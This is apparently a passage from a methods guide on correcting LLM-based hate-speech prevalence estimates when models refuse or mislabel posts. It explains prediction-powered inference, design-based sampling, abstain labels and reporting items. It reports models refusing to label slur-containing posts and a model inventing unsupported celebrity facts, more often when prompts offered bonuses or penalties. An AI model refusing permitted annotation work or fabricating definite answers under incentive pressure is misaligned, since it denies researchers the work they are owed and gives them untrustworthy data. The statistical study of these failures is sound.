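Labels from real models contain errors, and a human sample of the refused posts can't correct mistakes in the answered ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many model labels with a few human ones to correct the total. With hateful posts coded as 1 and benign posts as 0, the simplest version is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y),

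where f is the model's label and Y the human one. The first average covers N posts that only the model has labelled. The second covers n posts with both labels and measures how far the model's labels raise or lower the total. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the rectifier, and they point out that survey statisticians already knew this version as the difference estimator.

Suppose a model labels 25% of 10,000 posts hateful. People then label another 400 random posts from the same source. The model labels 108 of these hateful, but it has missed 26 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 10 benign ones, so the people find 124. The model's labels are therefore too low by 16 / 400 = 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 29%. The 95% margin of error is

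1.96 × √[var(f − Y) / n + var(f) / N],

which comes to about 3.0 points. Using only the 400 human labels would give 31%, with a margin of 4.5 points.

Poor model labels don't bias the estimate, but they can make it less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) avoids this by adapting to the quality of the model's labels. With the original method, when the human sample is a small part of the corpus, the model labels help only if the share of truly hateful posts is more than 50 percentage points higher among posts the model labelled hateful than among those it labelled benign. This test follows from a variance formula in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026).

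In the example, the difference is 91% − 9% = 82 points. For Zephyr's hate-speech labels in Kotte's study, it is 68% − 24%, or about 45 points (the two percentages are rounded). The original method would therefore have made Zephyr's estimate less precise, even though its total happened to be exactly right.

### What to do when the model's label is missing

Song and colleagues list three assumptions behind the original method. The posts with human labels must come from the same population as the rest, the model must not have learned from those human labels, and every post must have the information needed to produce a model label. A refusal breaks the last assumption in practice, because the formula needs a value of f for every post.

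The user can fix this by entering the same placeholder for every refused post, as long as the human sample includes refused posts in their natural proportion. The choice of placeholder doesn't bias the result, because the human labels correct it. It does affect the precision. The table assumes a much larger corpus with the same proportions as the 1,000 posts, and 200 random human labels:

| Placeholder for a refused post | Average before correction | Expected correction, in points | Margin of error, in points |
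|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (benign) | 18.0% | +12.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 (hateful) | 33.5% | −3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.78 (from an earlier audit) | 30.1% | −0.1 | 2.3 |

All three give 30% on average. Without model labels, the margin would be 6.4 points.

The method fails if people label only posts that the model answered. In this corpus they would find no errors, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 21.3%. More human labels would only make the user more confident in the wrong number. Song and colleagues similarly point out that every method they compare, including one that uses only the human labels, is biased if whether a post has a human label depends on what that label would have been.

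### Design-based supervised learning

Random sampling is wasteful when most problems occur in a small part of the corpus. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method that lets the user sample some posts more heavily. Design-based supervised learning gives each post a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g).

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and any other useful information. R is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the user chose it for human labelling. The user can average the corrected labels to get the prevalence, or use them in a regression. Individual values can look odd, for example well above 1, but the errors cancel out on average.

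The user must know π for every post, and it must never be zero. It can depend on what the model did, so the user can sample refused posts more heavily than answered ones. In the audit above, π was 50/155 for each refused post, so each coded post stood for 3.1 refused posts, which gives the same 30.1%. But π was zero for the answered posts, so that estimate relied on their labels being correct.

Suppose the user also checks a random 100 of the 845 answered posts and finds three hateful posts that the model had labelled benign. Each represents 8.45 posts, so together they add about 25 hateful posts and raise the estimate to 32.6%, with a margin of about 3 points. Even a low error rate among the answered posts can therefore matter as much as the uncertainty about the refused ones.

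Such checks are needed even when the model is highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, model labels were 90% accurate, yet when a regression used them without correction, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. It can also help to store the model's probabilities for all labels, not just the winning label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that doing so can affect how precise these combined estimates are.

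### How often labelling choices change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often model labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, collecting 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

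On a balanced measure of these errors, the risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the strongest models and 50% for the smallest, compared with about 63% for conclusions drawn at random. Most errors were missed differences. The risk approached 70% when the result with human labels was close to the threshold for significance. More accurate models had a lower risk, but prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk.

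Although the prompt has a small effect on average, a researcher who wanted a particular result could pick from the models and prompts tested to produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and to hide 98.1% of the real differences. The researcher could also exploit the rule for refusals, since dropping them can produce quite different comparisons between groups than counting them as hateful.

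These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. But the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so real corpora contain harder texts than the ones tested.

Baumann and colleagues found that two correction methods, design-based supervised learning and a related one, reduced false positives to the intended level but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave about 10% false positives, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. This is presumably partly because 100 labels are too few to detect most differences, real or not. The corrections therefore seem better suited to estimating a total than to finding small differences with few human labels.

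### "Declined", "cannot tell" and "neutral"

An abstain label gives the model a way out, but a single one can mix up three situations that need different treatment:

| Outcome | Meaning | Treatment in the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | The model won't label the text | Missing, so use bounds or a human sample |
| Cannot tell | The text lacks information that the definition requires | Report separately, or state a rule for assigning a label |
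| Neutral | The text takes no side | An ordinary label |

The definition of a category affects how often "cannot tell" is the right answer. Mamaev and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 five published definitions of protest. One counts gatherings of three or more people, while another requires at least 50, and news reports often leave out the size of the crowd. Across the definitions and models, the share of texts labelled indeterminate ranged from 8.6% to 63.2%. In the 63.2% case, Gemma labelled 9.1% of the texts as protests, so its total could be anywhere from 9.1% to 72.3%, depending on how the indeterminate texts are counted. The researchers recorded failed requests as missing rather than indeterminate.

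Models can also use the abstain label too rarely. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three models short texts that named a celebrity but contained nothing about the person's occupation, age or country. One read "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The models had to label only what the text stated or clearly implied, so the right answer was "cannot determine". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave that answer every time for these three fields. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's real occupation in 17.0% of cases, age group in 14.9% and country in 6.8%. It never filled in these fields for invented names.

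Checking such labels against an encyclopaedia wouldn't reveal the problem, because 98.6% of the definite labels were true of the celebrity. The share of unsupported occupations rose to 29.3% when the prompt promised a bonus for each definite label, and to 25.7% when it warned that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project. Users who want honest abstentions should therefore be careful with instructions that reward answers or threaten penalties for errors.

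Adding a reminder that the person might only share a name with a celebrity removed all of these errors, but it also made GPT-5.6 Luna abstain too often on gender. When pronouns in the text showed the person's gender, the model answered "cannot determine" 11.2% of the time, up from 8.0%. Replacing the names with a placeholder removed both problems, but that isn't possible when the label depends on who the text is about.

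Neither study offered a separate label for declining, so neither shows how reliably a model would distinguish "I won't label this" from "the text doesn't say". A user who offers both labels can check whether the model separates them correctly by reading a sample of the texts given each one. Texts with slurs that are labelled "cannot tell" may well be refusals.

### Classifiers with no refusal to give

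A classifier trained for one task can't return a refusal or a request for clarification, because it outputs only a score for each label. It will also label an empty post or a text in a language missing from its training data, unless the user sends items that score below a set threshold to a person.

*Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of ModernBERT, a small model for analysing text, came close to commercial language models on micro-F1, an accuracy score pooled over all labels. The task was to classify how people talk about homelessness, using 16 labels that can apply together.

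Totals can be wrong even when every text has a label. Karr and colleagues compared each label's share of texts under six prompted language models with its share in 1,698 human-labelled texts. On average, the models overstated opposition to local housing or shelters by 11.5 percentage points and understated factual claims by 30.5 points. Qwen 2.5 7B overstated opposition by 27.4 points and GPT-4.1 by 4.0. The gap between the model and human shares is the same quantity as the correction in prediction-powered inference, so a trained classifier needs the same human sample.

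Refusals can also affect a classifier trained on the language model's labels. Karr and colleagues warn that such a classifier inherits some of the language model's errors. If the language model refused the worst posts and the user dropped them, the training data will contain few examples of the most severe hate speech. The classifier will still label such posts in the full corpus, and may label them as benign. People should therefore label some of the refused posts before training.

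### What a report should state

Readers can't judge a total based on a model's labels unless they know how the researchers produced it. Reiter and colleagues varied only the model, whether it labelled tweets one at a time or six at a time, whether it also gave a confidence score, and how the prompt combined two questions. Their estimates of how many of the same tweets contained hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Repeating a run with the same settings gave similar labels, so consistent results from one set-up don't show that another reasonable set-up would give similar results.

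For the 1,000-post corpus, a full account would cover the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version requested and returned, provider and dates |
| Prompt | Full text, including definitions, label order and number of posts per request |
| Reading method | First token, written text or schema, with any mask, prefilled opening or calibration |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit, reasoning setting and retry rule |
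| Missing labels | Separate counts of refusals, blocked responses and unusable replies, by topic or group |
| Abstentions | Separate counts of "declined" and "cannot tell" |
| Human check | How the user chose the posts, and the result: 50 of 155 refused posts, 39 hateful and 11 benign |
| Rule for refusals | The treatment used, with the bounds (18.0% to 33.5%) and the audited estimate (30.1% ± 1.5 points) |

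The true class of most refused posts is unknown, so the counts by class have to come from the human sample. Even a single failure is easy to report. Reiter and colleagues state that they dropped one unusable reply out of 756,000, and they identify the model and settings that produced it.

Bruinsma and colleagues stored the model name returned with each reply because some providers change which model a name refers to. Mamaev and colleagues recommend reporting how much the labels change under a competing definition and when only the wording differs. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. Researchers should register their rule for handling refusals at the same time, because if they choose it after seeing the totals, they can pick the rule that gives the most convenient result.
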